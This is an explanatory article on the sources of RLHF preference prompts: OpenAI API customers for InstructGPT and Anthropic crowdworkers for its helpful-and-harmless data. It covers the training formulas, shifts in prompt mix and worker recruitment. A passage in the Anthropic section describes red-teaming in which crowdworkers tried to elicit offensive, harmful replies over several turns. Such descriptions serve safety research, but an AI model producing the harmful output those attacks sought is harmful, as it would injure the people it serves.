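# Early API Users and Crowdworkers as Sources of Preference Prompts

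## What a preference prompt is and how its source can affect a model

A preference prompt is a request to which a language model gives two or more answers for a person to compare. Developers of chat assistants collect these comparisons because pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of internet text, does not by itself make the model follow instructions. The comparisons add information about which answers people prefer. Training on this information is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

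Two papers from 2022 describe early collections of preference prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models from GPT-3, largely with requests that early customers of its programming interface (API) had typed into a trial web page, the Playground. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid crowdworkers, mostly on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to write requests and choose between answers. Neither company chose its group to resemble the general public, which took up chat assistants after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. How much that matters depends on what a request does to a model during training.

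### One request through three stages

Ouyang and colleagues made up examples to show the kinds of requests their customers typed, including "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career."

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a contractor, whom OpenAI called a labeler, reads the request and writes a good answer. The answer might list five ideas, from asking for a new project to taking an evening course. Training then adjusts the model to give this answer a higher probability. The model learns by imitation what a reply to such a request looks like.

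The next step is to train the reward model. The fine-tuned assistant writes several answers to the career request, and a labeler ranks them. One answer might offer five concrete ideas, another seven, and a third might be a lecture on burnout. OpenAI showed its labelers four to nine answers at a time. Four ranked answers yield six pairs and nine yield thirty-six, and each pair records which answer the labeler placed higher. The reward model, which is separate from the assistant, learns from these pairs to give an answer to a request a single score, which is higher when people would tend to prefer that answer. Anthropic calls it a preference model.

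The career request comes up again in the reinforcement learning stage, this time without a labeler. The assistant writes a new answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's dataset for this stage contained only customers' requests, with no human labels. A prompt therefore serves first to collect human judgments of answers, and later to train the assistant using the reward model's approximation of those judgments.

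A request does not always go through all three stages. Labelers wrote most of OpenAI's SFT prompts, and Bai and colleagues had no stage in which the model learned to imitate human-written answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a later method that combines the reward model and the reinforcement learning in one step, but it still trains the model on prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer.

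### Both formulas average over prompts

The reward model's training minimizes a pairwise loss. In lighter notation than that of Ouyang and colleagues, it is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\;\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{\text{pairs}} -\log\sigma(z), \qquad z = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the other answer. The reward model gives an answer the score $r(x,y)$, and $z$ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns this difference into a probability. $N$ is the number of prompts, $K$ is the number of answers ranked for a prompt and $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs they form. The inner sum runs over those pairs and the outer sum over all prompts. If the five-idea answer scores 1.2 and the lecture 0.2, the model predicts that a labeler will prefer the five-idea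 answer with probability 0.73, and the loss on that pair is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would rise to 1.31.

Reinforcement learning then maximizes

$$\text{objective} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big[R(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(x)\big], \qquad \text{KL}(x) = \sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big]$$

$N$ is now the number of prompts in the dataset for this stage, and $R(x)$ is the average score $r(x,y)$ of the assistant's own answers to prompt $x$. $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the assistant in training writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the same probability just after supervised fine-tuning. $\text{KL}(x)$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the assistant's answers have moved from that starting point, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the assistant near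 the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. InstructGPT's full objective has one more term, which rewards the assistant for still predicting ordinary pretraining text and does not use customer prompts.

Both expressions are averages over $x$, so both depend on the prompt distribution, the mix of requests in the data. Sort the prompts into types, let $p_t$ be the share of type $t$ and $L_t$ the average loss on it, and the total is

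$$L = \sum_t p_t L_t$$

Cutting the loss by 0.3 on a prompt type that makes up 90% of the data lowers the total loss by 0.27, while the same cut on a type that makes up 10% lowers it by only 0.03. When training minimizes the total loss, improving on the rare type therefore helps little.

A type's share is only part of its weight, so that conclusion needs some care. OpenAI's formula divides by the number of pairs, so a prompt with nine ranked answers counts no more than one with four. Bai and colleagues gave every comparison equal weight, and a typical conversation contained about four, so longer conversations counted for more. A pair also pulls less on the model once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin. From the loss above, the pull is $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the preferred answer's lead in score. The pull is about 0.05 at a lead of 3, and 0.73 when the preferred answer trails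 by 1. A rare type that the model still gets wrong can therefore outweigh a common type that it ranks correctly by a wide margin. However, OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so leads of 3 were unlikely to be typical, and the common types probably kept most of their pull. Some prompts teach the model little however common they are. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that prompts whose answers are all similar give a weak signal, and its example is "Are you an AI assistant?"

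### What happens when the mix changes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reward model scores answers to only two types of request, business copy and personal advice. Its error is the share of answer pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people liked less, so guessing would give an error of 50%.

| Request type | Reward-model error | Share in training | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
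| Business copy | 20% | 90% | 40% |
| Personal advice | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| **Average error** | | **22%** | **32%** |

The reward model's average error is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22% on the training prompts and 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 40% = 32% in use. A developer who tests the model on fresh prompts from the old source will measure 22% and miss the increase. The 10-point increase is the product of the 50-point shift in the mix of requests and the 20-point difference in error between the two types. If either is near zero, the source of the prompts hardly matters for average error, even if the people who wrote them are unusual.

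If the model generalizes well, what it learns from business copy carries over to advice, and its error on advice might be 22%. The averages would then be 20.2% and 21.2%, a difference few tests would detect.

There are decent reasons to take this counter-case seriously. One comes from the mathematics of the reinforcement learning stage. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem. With $\pi^*$ for the best possible assistant, it amounts to

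$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor, set for each prompt so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula has no term for how common a prompt is, so prompt shares would not affect the result of this stage if the reward were correct and the model were flexible enough to reach the optimum on every prompt. In practice, shares can matter because the reward model makes errors and one set of parameters has to serve all prompts.

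Experiments on deep networks partly support this. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) gave some training examples more weight than others. The weights mattered early in training but lost their effect over repeated passes through the data if the network could separate all of its training examples. Bai and colleagues typically trained their preference models for a single pass, which seems closer to the early phase, when weights still matter.

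The same team ran an experiment close to the two-type example with real data. They mixed comparisons from helpfulness conversations with comparisons from red-team prompts, which crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful answers, and raised the weight on the red-team comparisons from 1 to 10. Larger models were much less sensitive to the proportions. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. But when the training data contained only one type, accuracy on the other dropped well below chance. This is close to a worst case because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict unusually strongly. When the team added summarization data to the mix, large models did equally well on both tasks.

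LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) directly measured the effect of changing prompts in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a small open reward model and a set of English texts with competing summaries, then translated the texts (the prompts), the summaries (the answers) or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% with everything in English, and it fell less when only the prompts were translated (to 70.3%) than when only the answers were (to 65.7%). Translation keeps the task and subject the same, though, and LeVine and colleagues left shifts of style and subject to future work, so they did not test a change such as moving from ad copy to personal advice.

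The theory is clearest about prompt types that are missing from training. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) proves, for its own variant of the training algorithm, that a performance guarantee carries over to a new prompt distribution if the ratio of each prompt's new share to its old share stays below some finite limit. The largest ratio in the table is 60/10, or 6, which is finite but gives only a loose guarantee. For a type missing from training, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. A model may still handle that type by generalizing, but this would need to be tested.

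### Who writes and who judges

The prompt writer supplies $x$ and so influences which situations the model practices. The judge decides which answer becomes $y_w$ and which becomes $y_l$, and so influences how that practice changes the model. A dataset full of marketing requests and a panel of judges who like cautious answers are separate causes, but they can produce similar-looking problems in the model.

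Training can also amplify the majority preference among judges, whoever wrote the prompt. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that when people disagree about two answers, the optimal RLHF model weights each answer by its share of support raised to the power $1/\beta$. With a 60–40 split, a starting model that favors neither answer, and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time. Changing the mix of prompts would not alter the result for that prompt.

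At OpenAI, customers wrote most of the prompts and contractors judged the responses. This separation makes it possible, at least in principle, to change one group while keeping the other the same, and Ouyang and colleagues did a little of each. To vary the judges, they split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%, although all five groups came from the same screened pool. To vary the writers, they compared InstructGPT with its baselines on prompts that customers had submitted to the older GPT-3 models. The results did not change significantly even though these prompts were less like instructions, but both sets of writers were OpenAI customers.

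Nobody asked the customer what they wanted, so a labeler who ranks five answers to the career request has to guess whether the customer wanted encouragement or a plan, and whether the request was a test for a product. The ranking records what a contractor thought the customer wanted, under instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote. It is weak evidence of the customers' own preferences, and the paper acknowledges that the two could differ.

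Anthropic's crowdworkers both wrote the prompts and judged the answers. In the helpfulness task, the person choosing an answer knew what the request meant, so the choice comes closer to a real asker's satisfaction. How close depends on whether someone paid to chat has a real need behind the question. But any quirk of the group affects both its topics and its tastes, so the two influences are hard to tell apart. The interface linked them further, because the conversation continued from the answer the worker picked, and each judgment therefore shaped the next prompt. Recruitment also linked them, because Bai and colleagues selected workers by spot-checking their writing, on the conjecture that people who wrote well would also judge well. Separating the influences requires someone else to judge the same conversations. Anthropic's researchers did this for about 320 comparisons and agreed with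 the crowdworkers roughly 63% of the time, which suggests that a different panel would have taught the model noticeably different preferences from the same prompts.

### Representative of whom

Representativeness is how closely a sample of people or prompts matches a stated target population, and the word has no definite meaning without that target. For prompts, a simple measure is the share of the sample that would have to change type to match the target's mix. In the invented example, that share is 50%. The early datasets have at least three possible targets.

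*Current customers* are the people already using a developer's product when the developer collects the data. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested InstructGPT on prompts from such customers, none of whom had contributed to training, and labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. This is good evidence that the training carried over to other customers of the same kind, at least as judged by contractors. A sample of customers still differs from a sample of their traffic, because a few heavy users can account for much of the traffic.

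*Eventual users* are the people who take up the product later. A dataset may match current customers perfectly and still resemble eventual users very little. Such a mismatch does not prove carelessness, because in early 2022 nobody could sample the users of a mass-market assistant that did not yet exist. Researchers can only check for a mismatch by comparing the old prompts with later records of use.

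*People affected* include many who never write a prompt, such as a tenant who receives a letter that a landlord drafted with an assistant. Reweighting prompts therefore cannot make a dataset represent them. Their interests can influence the model only through the judges, the instructions those judges follow, or the developer's own rules. Ouyang and colleagues note a related conflict between a company and its users. The company may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

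## How OpenAI customers' prompts came to train InstructGPT

The customers whose prompts trained InstructGPT first needed access to OpenAI's API, and for most of the project OpenAI chose who got it. OpenAI (2020) announced the API on June 11, 2020 as a private beta. Anyone could request access, but OpenAI admitted only customers and uses it had approved. OpenAI described the API as a tool for "virtually any English language task." Early partners included the search company Algolia, the study-app maker Quizlet, and Reddit. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* also names Replika, which makes a companion chatbot, and Casetext, a legal research company.

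Applicants for API access filled in a form about their background and reasons for wanting access, and OpenAI admitted them in batches, according to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*, a page from an online programming course. By September 22, 2020, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020).

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues write that the first seeds of the API waitlist were OpenAI employees, "biasing the ultimate group toward our own networks." They do not explain how the seeding worked or how many customers came through it. By March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were building on the API, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), so people whom employees knew personally were probably a small share of the total by then. Friends of those people may have been a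 larger share, but the paper gives no figures.

OpenAI also cut off customers who used the API for harassment, spam or radicalization, and it reviewed every product before launch. Reviewers asked how open-ended the product was, how risky it was and who would use it. OpenAI considered products especially easy to misuse if they let people generate large amounts of free-form text. Customers who were only experimenting did not have to pass the review.

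OpenAI dropped the API waitlist for developers in supported countries on November 18, 2021 (OpenAI, 2021). AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) names Cuba, Iran and Russia among the countries that remained excluded. That day OpenAI also published a list of banned content, including sexual material and political campaigning. It made InstructGPT the default on the API ten weeks later, so open sign-up and the new list could have affected only the last training prompts, if any.

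### Labelers wrote the first prompts

GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so its customers seldom typed instructions. Someone who wanted baby names might type a heading and the first two entries of a numbered list, then let the model continue. OpenAI wanted a model that people could simply ask for ten names, but it had few requests of that kind to train on, so it asked its labelers to write some in three ways.

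For plain prompts, labelers made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction and several worked examples. The instruction might be to give the sentiment of a tweet, and the examples would be tweets with the answer "Positive" or "Negative." OpenAI turned each set of $K$ examples into $K$ training items, each with one example as the question and the other $K-1$ as context. A labeler who wrote one instruction and five tweets produced five items, so the count of labeler-written prompts is higher than the number of separate ideas behind them.

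For user-based prompts, OpenAI asked labelers to write prompts for the uses that applicants on the API waitlist had described. To keep the applicants anonymous, a separate labeler first read a list of applications and turned them into vague, high-level tasks without identifying details. The prompts may therefore reflect the plans of some people who were still waiting for access.

OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on the labelers' prompts and answers. It released this model on the API as a beta in January 2021, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The customer prompts in the later datasets came mainly from people trying out this model. The labelers may have influenced those prompts, since people tend to repeat the kinds of request that a model handles well. Ouyang and colleagues did not test for this.

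### Which customer prompts OpenAI kept

OpenAI took prompts only from the Playground. It left out the requests that customers' finished products sent to the API because of concerns about consent. Whenever a customer switched to an InstructGPT model, the Playground showed an alert that OpenAI could use prompts to those models for training. OpenAI posted the same notice in its Slack channel for developers. The people typing into a finished product were usually the customer's own users, who never saw the Playground. The notice gave customers with confidential material a reason to stay with the older models, so it may have kept some kinds of work out of the data.

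The restriction to Playground prompts excluded much of the API's use. OpenAI reported that in March 2021 more than 300 applications ran on GPT-3 and the API generated an average of 4.5 billion words a day. A shopper's question to a store's support bot could contribute to InstructGPT only if an OpenAI customer pasted it into the Playground. Labelers also lacked context. OpenAI at first asked them to mark answers as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how anyone would use the answer. Ouyang and colleagues link the difficulty partly to the use of Playground prompts, which show a customer's experiment rather than the eventual product.

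The Playground also came with a library of OpenAI's own starter prompts, which customers could edit, for dozens of uses, such as a Spreadsheet Generator, a Grammar Corrector and an Airport Code Extractor. One of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues made up to illustrate GPT-3 use turns faulty sentences into "Standard American English," much as a grammar corrector does. Some customers' prompts were thus probably variations on OpenAI's examples, though an invented illustration is weak evidence of how many.

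OpenAI then removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that shared a long opening. This reduced the weight of repeated templates, which many finished products use to prompt a language model, but it did so unevenly. Suppose a customer tried one advertising template on fifty products. Most of the prompts would be removed if the instruction came before the product description, because they would start the same way, but all fifty could stay if the description came first.

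A cap limited how much any one customer could contribute, so the data represented customers more evenly than a sample of their traffic would have. Ouyang and colleagues give the limit as 200 prompts per user ID in the main text but roughly 200 per organization in the appendix. A company with ten accounts could contribute 2,000 prompts under the first rule but only about 200 under the second. Under the second rule, no organization could supply more than about 0.6% of the 31,144 prompts used for reinforcement learning.

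The same discrepancy appears in the descriptions of the training, validation and test splits, which are based on user IDs in the main text and on organizations in the appendix. Splitting by organization would keep colleagues' prompts in the same set. If OpenAI split by user ID instead, prompts from one colleague could have been used for training and prompts from another working on the same product for testing, which would make the test on new customers somewhat easier than it looks.

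OpenAI also removed personal data, but two accounts differ on how. According to OpenAI, human annotators removed personally identifiable information from prompts before training, whereas the paper describes OpenAI as filtering out the prompts that contained it. Filtering would change the mix of prompts more, because it would remove a whole cover letter rather than just the name in it, and prompts about people's own lives are more likely to contain such details. Neither account gives the number of prompts affected.

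Labelers filtered the prompts one last time as they worked. OpenAI asked them to skip any whose purpose was very unclear and, in general, any they lacked the expertise to handle, though some labelers used a translation service for simple requests in other languages. The prompts used for reinforcement learning were not filtered this way, so InstructGPT could have been trained on technical or foreign-language requests of a kind that was rare in the reward model's training data.

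### Labelers' and customers' shares at each stage

The two groups of writers had very different shares at the three stages of training.

| Training stage | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers | Customers' share | Estimated number of customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% | 870 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% | 5,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% | 5,200 |

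OpenAI customers supplied all the prompts used for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, most of those used to train its reward model, and only a small share of those used for supervised fine-tuning.

The last column gives estimates, not OpenAI's own counts. Ouyang and colleagues report an average of 6.01 prompts per customer in the reinforcement learning set, so its 31,144 prompts came from about 5,200 customers. The other two estimates use averages of 5.35 and 1.65. The same customers may appear in several rows, so the rows can't be added to get a total. A "customer" may also be an organization, in which case more than 5,200 people could have typed the prompts. The API had tens of thousands of developers in March 2021, meaning at least 20,000, so these contributors were about a quarter of them at most.

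The average of six prompts per customer could come from a very uneven spread. Even if all 5,200 customers wrote at least one prompt and none wrote more than 200, about 130 of them could have written 83% of the set. The real spread was probably less extreme, but the published figures do not rule out one this uneven.

The validation data, which OpenAI held back from training, does contain heavy users. Its 16,185 reinforcement learning prompts averaged 31.55 per customer, which implies about 510 customers. They made up about 9% of the customers in the two sets combined but wrote about 34% of the prompts. On average, customers in the validation set wrote about five times as many prompts as those in the training set. A random division of customers would have given the two sets similar averages, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Ouyang and colleagues give no reason for it.

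### What the customers asked for

Contractors sorted the customer prompts in the reward-model data into ten categories. The table gives each category's share and median prompt length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The examples paraphrase prompts the researchers invented.

| Category | Share | Median length | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | 52 | Write a Facebook ad aimed at parents |
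| Open question answering (QA) | 12.4% | 18 | Say who built the Statue of Liberty |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 36 | Suggest ten science fiction books |
| Chat | 8.4% | 240 | Continue a dialogue with Marv, a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewrite | 6.6% | 99 | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarization | 4.2% | 284 | Sum up a support chat and list the complaints |
| Classification | 3.5% | 124 | Rate a text's sarcasm from 1 to 10 |
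| Other | 3.5% | 72 | Look up "cowboy" on Google |
| Closed QA | 2.6% | 166 | Give the moral of a story in the prompt |
| Extraction | 1.9% | 149 | List the place names in a news article |

Open questions rely on what the model learned in training, while closed questions usually come with the material needed to answer them. Generation and brainstorming together made up about 57% of the prompts. Classification and both kinds of question answering made up about 18%, although these tasks were standard in the academic datasets then used to train models to follow instructions. The prompts for reinforcement learning had a similar mix.

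These categories describe the form of a request and leave out its subject and purpose. The Facebook ad, a short story about a bear at the beach, and rap lyrics based on a news article all count as generation. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the data was business writing and how much was play. The researchers chose their examples, which include both, to illustrate the categories, so the examples don't show the proportions either.

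Labelers also marked 3.9% of the test prompts as requests for advice, like the career question in the previous section. In the reward-model training data, 26.3% of the prompts set explicit constraints beyond safety ones, such as a length limit. In 15.5%, the customer supplied the start of a text for the model to continue, so some habits people had formed with GPT-3 persisted. Labelers found 7.9% of the training prompts ambiguous. These percentages are rougher than those in the table because OpenAI changed its labels during the project and did not apply every label to every prompt.

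Most prompts were short, but some were much longer. The median reinforcement learning prompt had 62 tokens, or about 45 English words, but the mean was 166 because some prompts included whole articles or transcripts. A quarter of the prompts had 19 tokens or fewer, and the longest had 2,044. The supervised fine-tuning prompts were longer, with a median of 283 tokens, mainly because the labelers' few-shot prompts included worked examples. Within that set, the median was 324 tokens for labelers' prompts and 67 for customers', so the set as a whole is a poor guide to what customers typed.

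Nearly all of the data was in English. An automatic classifier labeled about 96% of some 110,000 items as English, but Ouyang and colleagues estimate that the true share may be 99% or higher because the classifier made mistakes. The rest included at least 20 other languages, such as Spanish, Chinese, Swahili and Tibetan. OpenAI had offered the API for English-language tasks from the start, so people who wanted to work in another language had less reason to apply. It also hired mostly English-speaking labelers, who were more likely to skip prompts in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues do not separate these two causes.

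### Were the customers developers?

OpenAI called its API customers developers, but it used the word for anyone building on the API, including people who did so only by writing prompts in English. The label therefore doesn't show that most of them were software developers in the usual sense. In March 2021 OpenAI reported that many of its developers had no traditional background in AI or software engineering, and that for several of them the API was their first experience of programming. However, "many" is imprecise, and OpenAI had an interest in presenting the product as easy to use. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins allowing customers to fine-tune GPT-3*, OpenAI's Rachel Lim likewise described access for developers without a machine learning background as a goal, which is weaker evidence than a count of actual users.

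No survey of OpenAI's customers by occupation seems to be public. The closest substitute is the *2021 State of the API Report*, for which Postman, a company that sells API tools, surveyed people who work with APIs. About half of the respondents considered themselves developers, which suggests that not everyone who works with APIs is a developer. But the survey covered APIs of every kind, and OpenAI's customers may have been more or less technical than Postman's respondents.

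The content of the prompts does not settle the matter either. Ouyang and colleagues say that code and non-English text together made up "a tiny minority" of the fine-tuning data. They give no separate figure for code, and none of the ten categories is about programming. If customers had used InstructGPT mainly for help with programming, the data would contain much more code. But a programmer building an advertising tool types requests for advertisements, so the scarcity of code is poor evidence that few customers were programmers.

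Code prompts may also have gone to Codex, a separate model for programming tasks that OpenAI offered in private beta through the same API during 2021. Customers in the beta had a better tool for code. Labelers also had instructions to skip code if they could not read it. Both explanations are inferences, and Codex cannot explain the months before it appeared.

The form of the prompts does show some technical habits. Many of the illustrative prompts set off pasted text with dashes or triple quotation marks, give several solved cases before the real one, or end with "1." so that the model will produce a list. These techniques make the output of a text-continuing model more predictable, and a customer could have learned them from OpenAI's prompt library without knowing how to program. It is therefore safer to describe the group as "people building products on the API or trying it out" than as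 "developers."

OpenAI was even less specific about where its developers lived. It said that in March 2021 the majority were spread across North America, Europe, Asia and Australia, which could describe almost any mix of countries.

### "Who are we aligning to?"

Ouyang and colleagues discuss the limits of this group in a section of their paper titled "Who are we aligning to?" They name the labelers first, then themselves as OpenAI's researchers, and then OpenAI's customers. The customers' prompts determine the training data, so the data reflects what customers, and sometimes their own users, thought worth asking for.

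The InstructGPT paper states that OpenAI's customers "are not representative of all potential or current users of language models," and are even less representative of everyone whom language models affect. One reason it gives is that customers were selected from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. This is good evidence that the people who built the dataset knew about the problem. But the paper does not compare the customers with any wider population by occupation, country, age or purpose, so it leaves open how large the mismatch was and which kinds of request it affected most.

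OpenAI wrote in its announcement of InstructGPT that the models also reflect "the preferences implicit in our API policies." The policies had this effect partly because people whose planned uses OpenAI rejected could not write prompts. Even so, labelers marked 6.9% of the reward-model training prompts as containing sensitive content, a category that included sexual, violent and political material.

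Ouyang and colleagues say they aimed to show that the technique could align a model with one group of people for one application. They do not argue that OpenAI's customers were the right people to learn from, and they suggest that later models could adapt to the preferences of different groups.

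## How Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the helpful and harmless prompts

Anthropic had no public product in early 2022, so it paid crowdworkers to think of things to ask, whereas OpenAI's customers opened the Playground because they already had something to try. The crowdworkers' prompts depended on the task Anthropic set and on the few dozen people who did most of the work.

### The task, turn by turn

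Anthropic's crowdworkers used a chat window that offered two answers at every turn. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version, which Anthropic used to compare its models and collect feedback. Anthropic told people to ask for help with any text-based task and allowed messages long enough to hold whole documents or programs.

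Bai and colleagues kept this design for the helpfulness data. A worker typed a question, task or remark on any topic of interest, then saw two answers, sometimes from the same model and sometimes from different ones. The worker picked the more helpful and honest answer and marked how strong the preference was. The chosen answer stayed in the conversation, and the worker typed the next message.

In one example from Anthropic's instructions, someone with a cat has just got a dog and asks how to introduce them. Anthropic praises an answer that recommends going slowly and giving each animal its own safe space. It marks down an answer that first asks for a fuller description of the pets. It also marks down one that offers a link to a pet website, because the model often made up web addresses. Bai and colleagues report that workers still often preferred answers with links that did not work.

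Anthropic dropped every comparison in which the worker chose the weakest preference on the scale. It had told workers to choose a button near the middle if the answers were equally good or equally bad, especially if both had serious problems, so dropping these comparisons probably removed some requests that the model handled easily and some that it could not handle at all.

The prompt in each comparison was the whole conversation up to that point, including the model's earlier answers, so only the first prompt in a conversation consisted entirely of the worker's own words. A typical conversation had about four prompts.

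For red-teaming, Anthropic had workers pick the more harmful answer instead of the more helpful one. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes the task. Workers had to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things." They first wrote a short description of their planned attack, then talked to the model for about four turns, picking an answer each time. At the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Each paid task consisted of five conversations, usually on five topics.

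Anthropic gave the red-teamers a short list of example topics and asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. It let them decide what counted as harmful. It also warned them about upsetting content and encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for it. This was sensible, but it probably left the data with fewer attacks on the subjects workers found most distressing.

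Workers always continued from the answer they picked, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on and red-team conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that red-teamers could exploit the model fully. They later concluded that the design had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised other developers to continue from the better answer. The design probably also left the data with fewer cases in which a user keeps pushing after the model has responded well.

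For its dialogue model, Google had some crowdworkers chat and others rate the answers, whereas Anthropic had the same workers do both. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) let the first group chat about any topic and had five people judge the quality of each answer. To collect safety data, they asked the first group to chat in three ways: naturally, on sensitive topics, and with the aim of breaking the model's safety rules. The raters then checked the answers against a written list of those rules. Anthropic had no separate mode for sincere requests on sensitive topics, although its researchers later suggested some.

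### Three tranches of data

Bai and colleagues collected their comparisons in three tranches, giving crowdworkers a better assistant to chat with each time. The main models had 52 billion parameters.

| Tranche | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Assistant with no preference training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same assistant, with a preference model choosing its best answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
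| Online | Assistants trained with RLHF and updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **118,000** | **44,000** |

In the base tranche, the first crowdworkers responded to an assistant whose manner came from 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all. Two of the researchers wrote these conversations without much planning, according to Askell and colleagues. Anthropic then trained the model to behave as if it had just read them, a technique called context distillation.

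For the second tranche, the assistant usually wrote 16 answers to each message. A preference model trained on the base tranche scored them, and workers saw only high-scoring answers. Judgments from the base tranche therefore influenced which answers later workers could choose between, and those answers became part of the later prompts.

Anthropic collected the third tranche over about five weeks, during which it let workers from Upwork, a freelancing site, edit one of the two answers. When a worker did so, Anthropic stored the edited answer as better than the original, instead of storing the worker's choice between the two answers. These edits account for less than 10% of the tranche, or fewer than 2,200 comparisons.

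Red-team comparisons fell from 49% of the first tranche to 4% of the second and none of the third, but Anthropic continued red-teaming. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022, including 7,871 on models trained with RLHF. To train the preference model that scored harmlessness, however, they used the 17,739 attacks on the largest model guided only by the fictional conversations. Most of the attacks Anthropic used to teach its models about harm were therefore devised against a model with little protection. People attacking a better-defended model might have tried different things.

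Bai and colleagues warn that they did not hold the group of crowdworkers fixed and that its quality probably improved during the project. A difference in requests between two tranches could therefore come from changes in the workers or from improvements in the assistant.

### Whom Anthropic recruited and kept

Anthropic first invited US workers on Mechanical Turk who held the Masters qualification, which Amazon gives to workers with a strong record. It also tried the general worker population and workers in other countries, but found the quality of their data considerably lower. Bai and colleagues based this judgment on spot-checks and did not study it systematically. The decision to exclude workers in other countries therefore rested on the researchers' impressions of their writing, and such impressions may favor fluent speakers of American English.

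About 20 of the invited workers produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic evaluated only these prolific workers, based on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. It then chose "select" workers to keep on for the rest of the project and banned a small number of others for very poor work. It hired more people on Upwork after similarly light checks.

Anthropic did not select workers by how well they agreed with one another or with its researchers about which answer was better. It tested a version of this by having workers review one another's conversations, but agreement was a poor guide to quality, partly because workers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Keeping only the workers with the highest scores would probably have led to simpler topics.

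Selection by writing has the opposite bias, favoring people who can keep finding new and elaborate things to discuss, while ordinary users often repeat the same plain requests. Anthropic also discouraged repetition. Bai and colleagues suspect that workers who had done the task many times may have drifted toward "more esoteric interactions." If so, the most experienced writers may have been the least like ordinary users, though the paper includes no measurement of this.

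Anthropic eventually had around 30 select workers, about half from each site. They regularly received the high-priority tasks, while a larger group of general Mechanical Turk workers received mainly red-team tasks, and less regularly. The select workers therefore probably wrote most of the helpfulness prompts, at least in the second and third tranches, when Anthropic collected little else.

The form of payment affected who wrote the most within the select group. Upwork workers earned an hourly rate, while Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed amount per task, which rewarded quick conversations. The two groups were about the same size, but the Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the select group's comparisons in a given week, or four to six times as many per person. However, Anthropic found it easier to get very high-quality conversations on Upwork.

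### How few people the data represents

The effective number of contributors is a way to put a figure on this concentration. If worker $i$ wrote a share $s_i$ of the data, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

If twenty people each write 5% of a dataset, the effective number of writers is 20. If one person writes nearly all of it, the effective number is close to 1, even if many others add a line or two.

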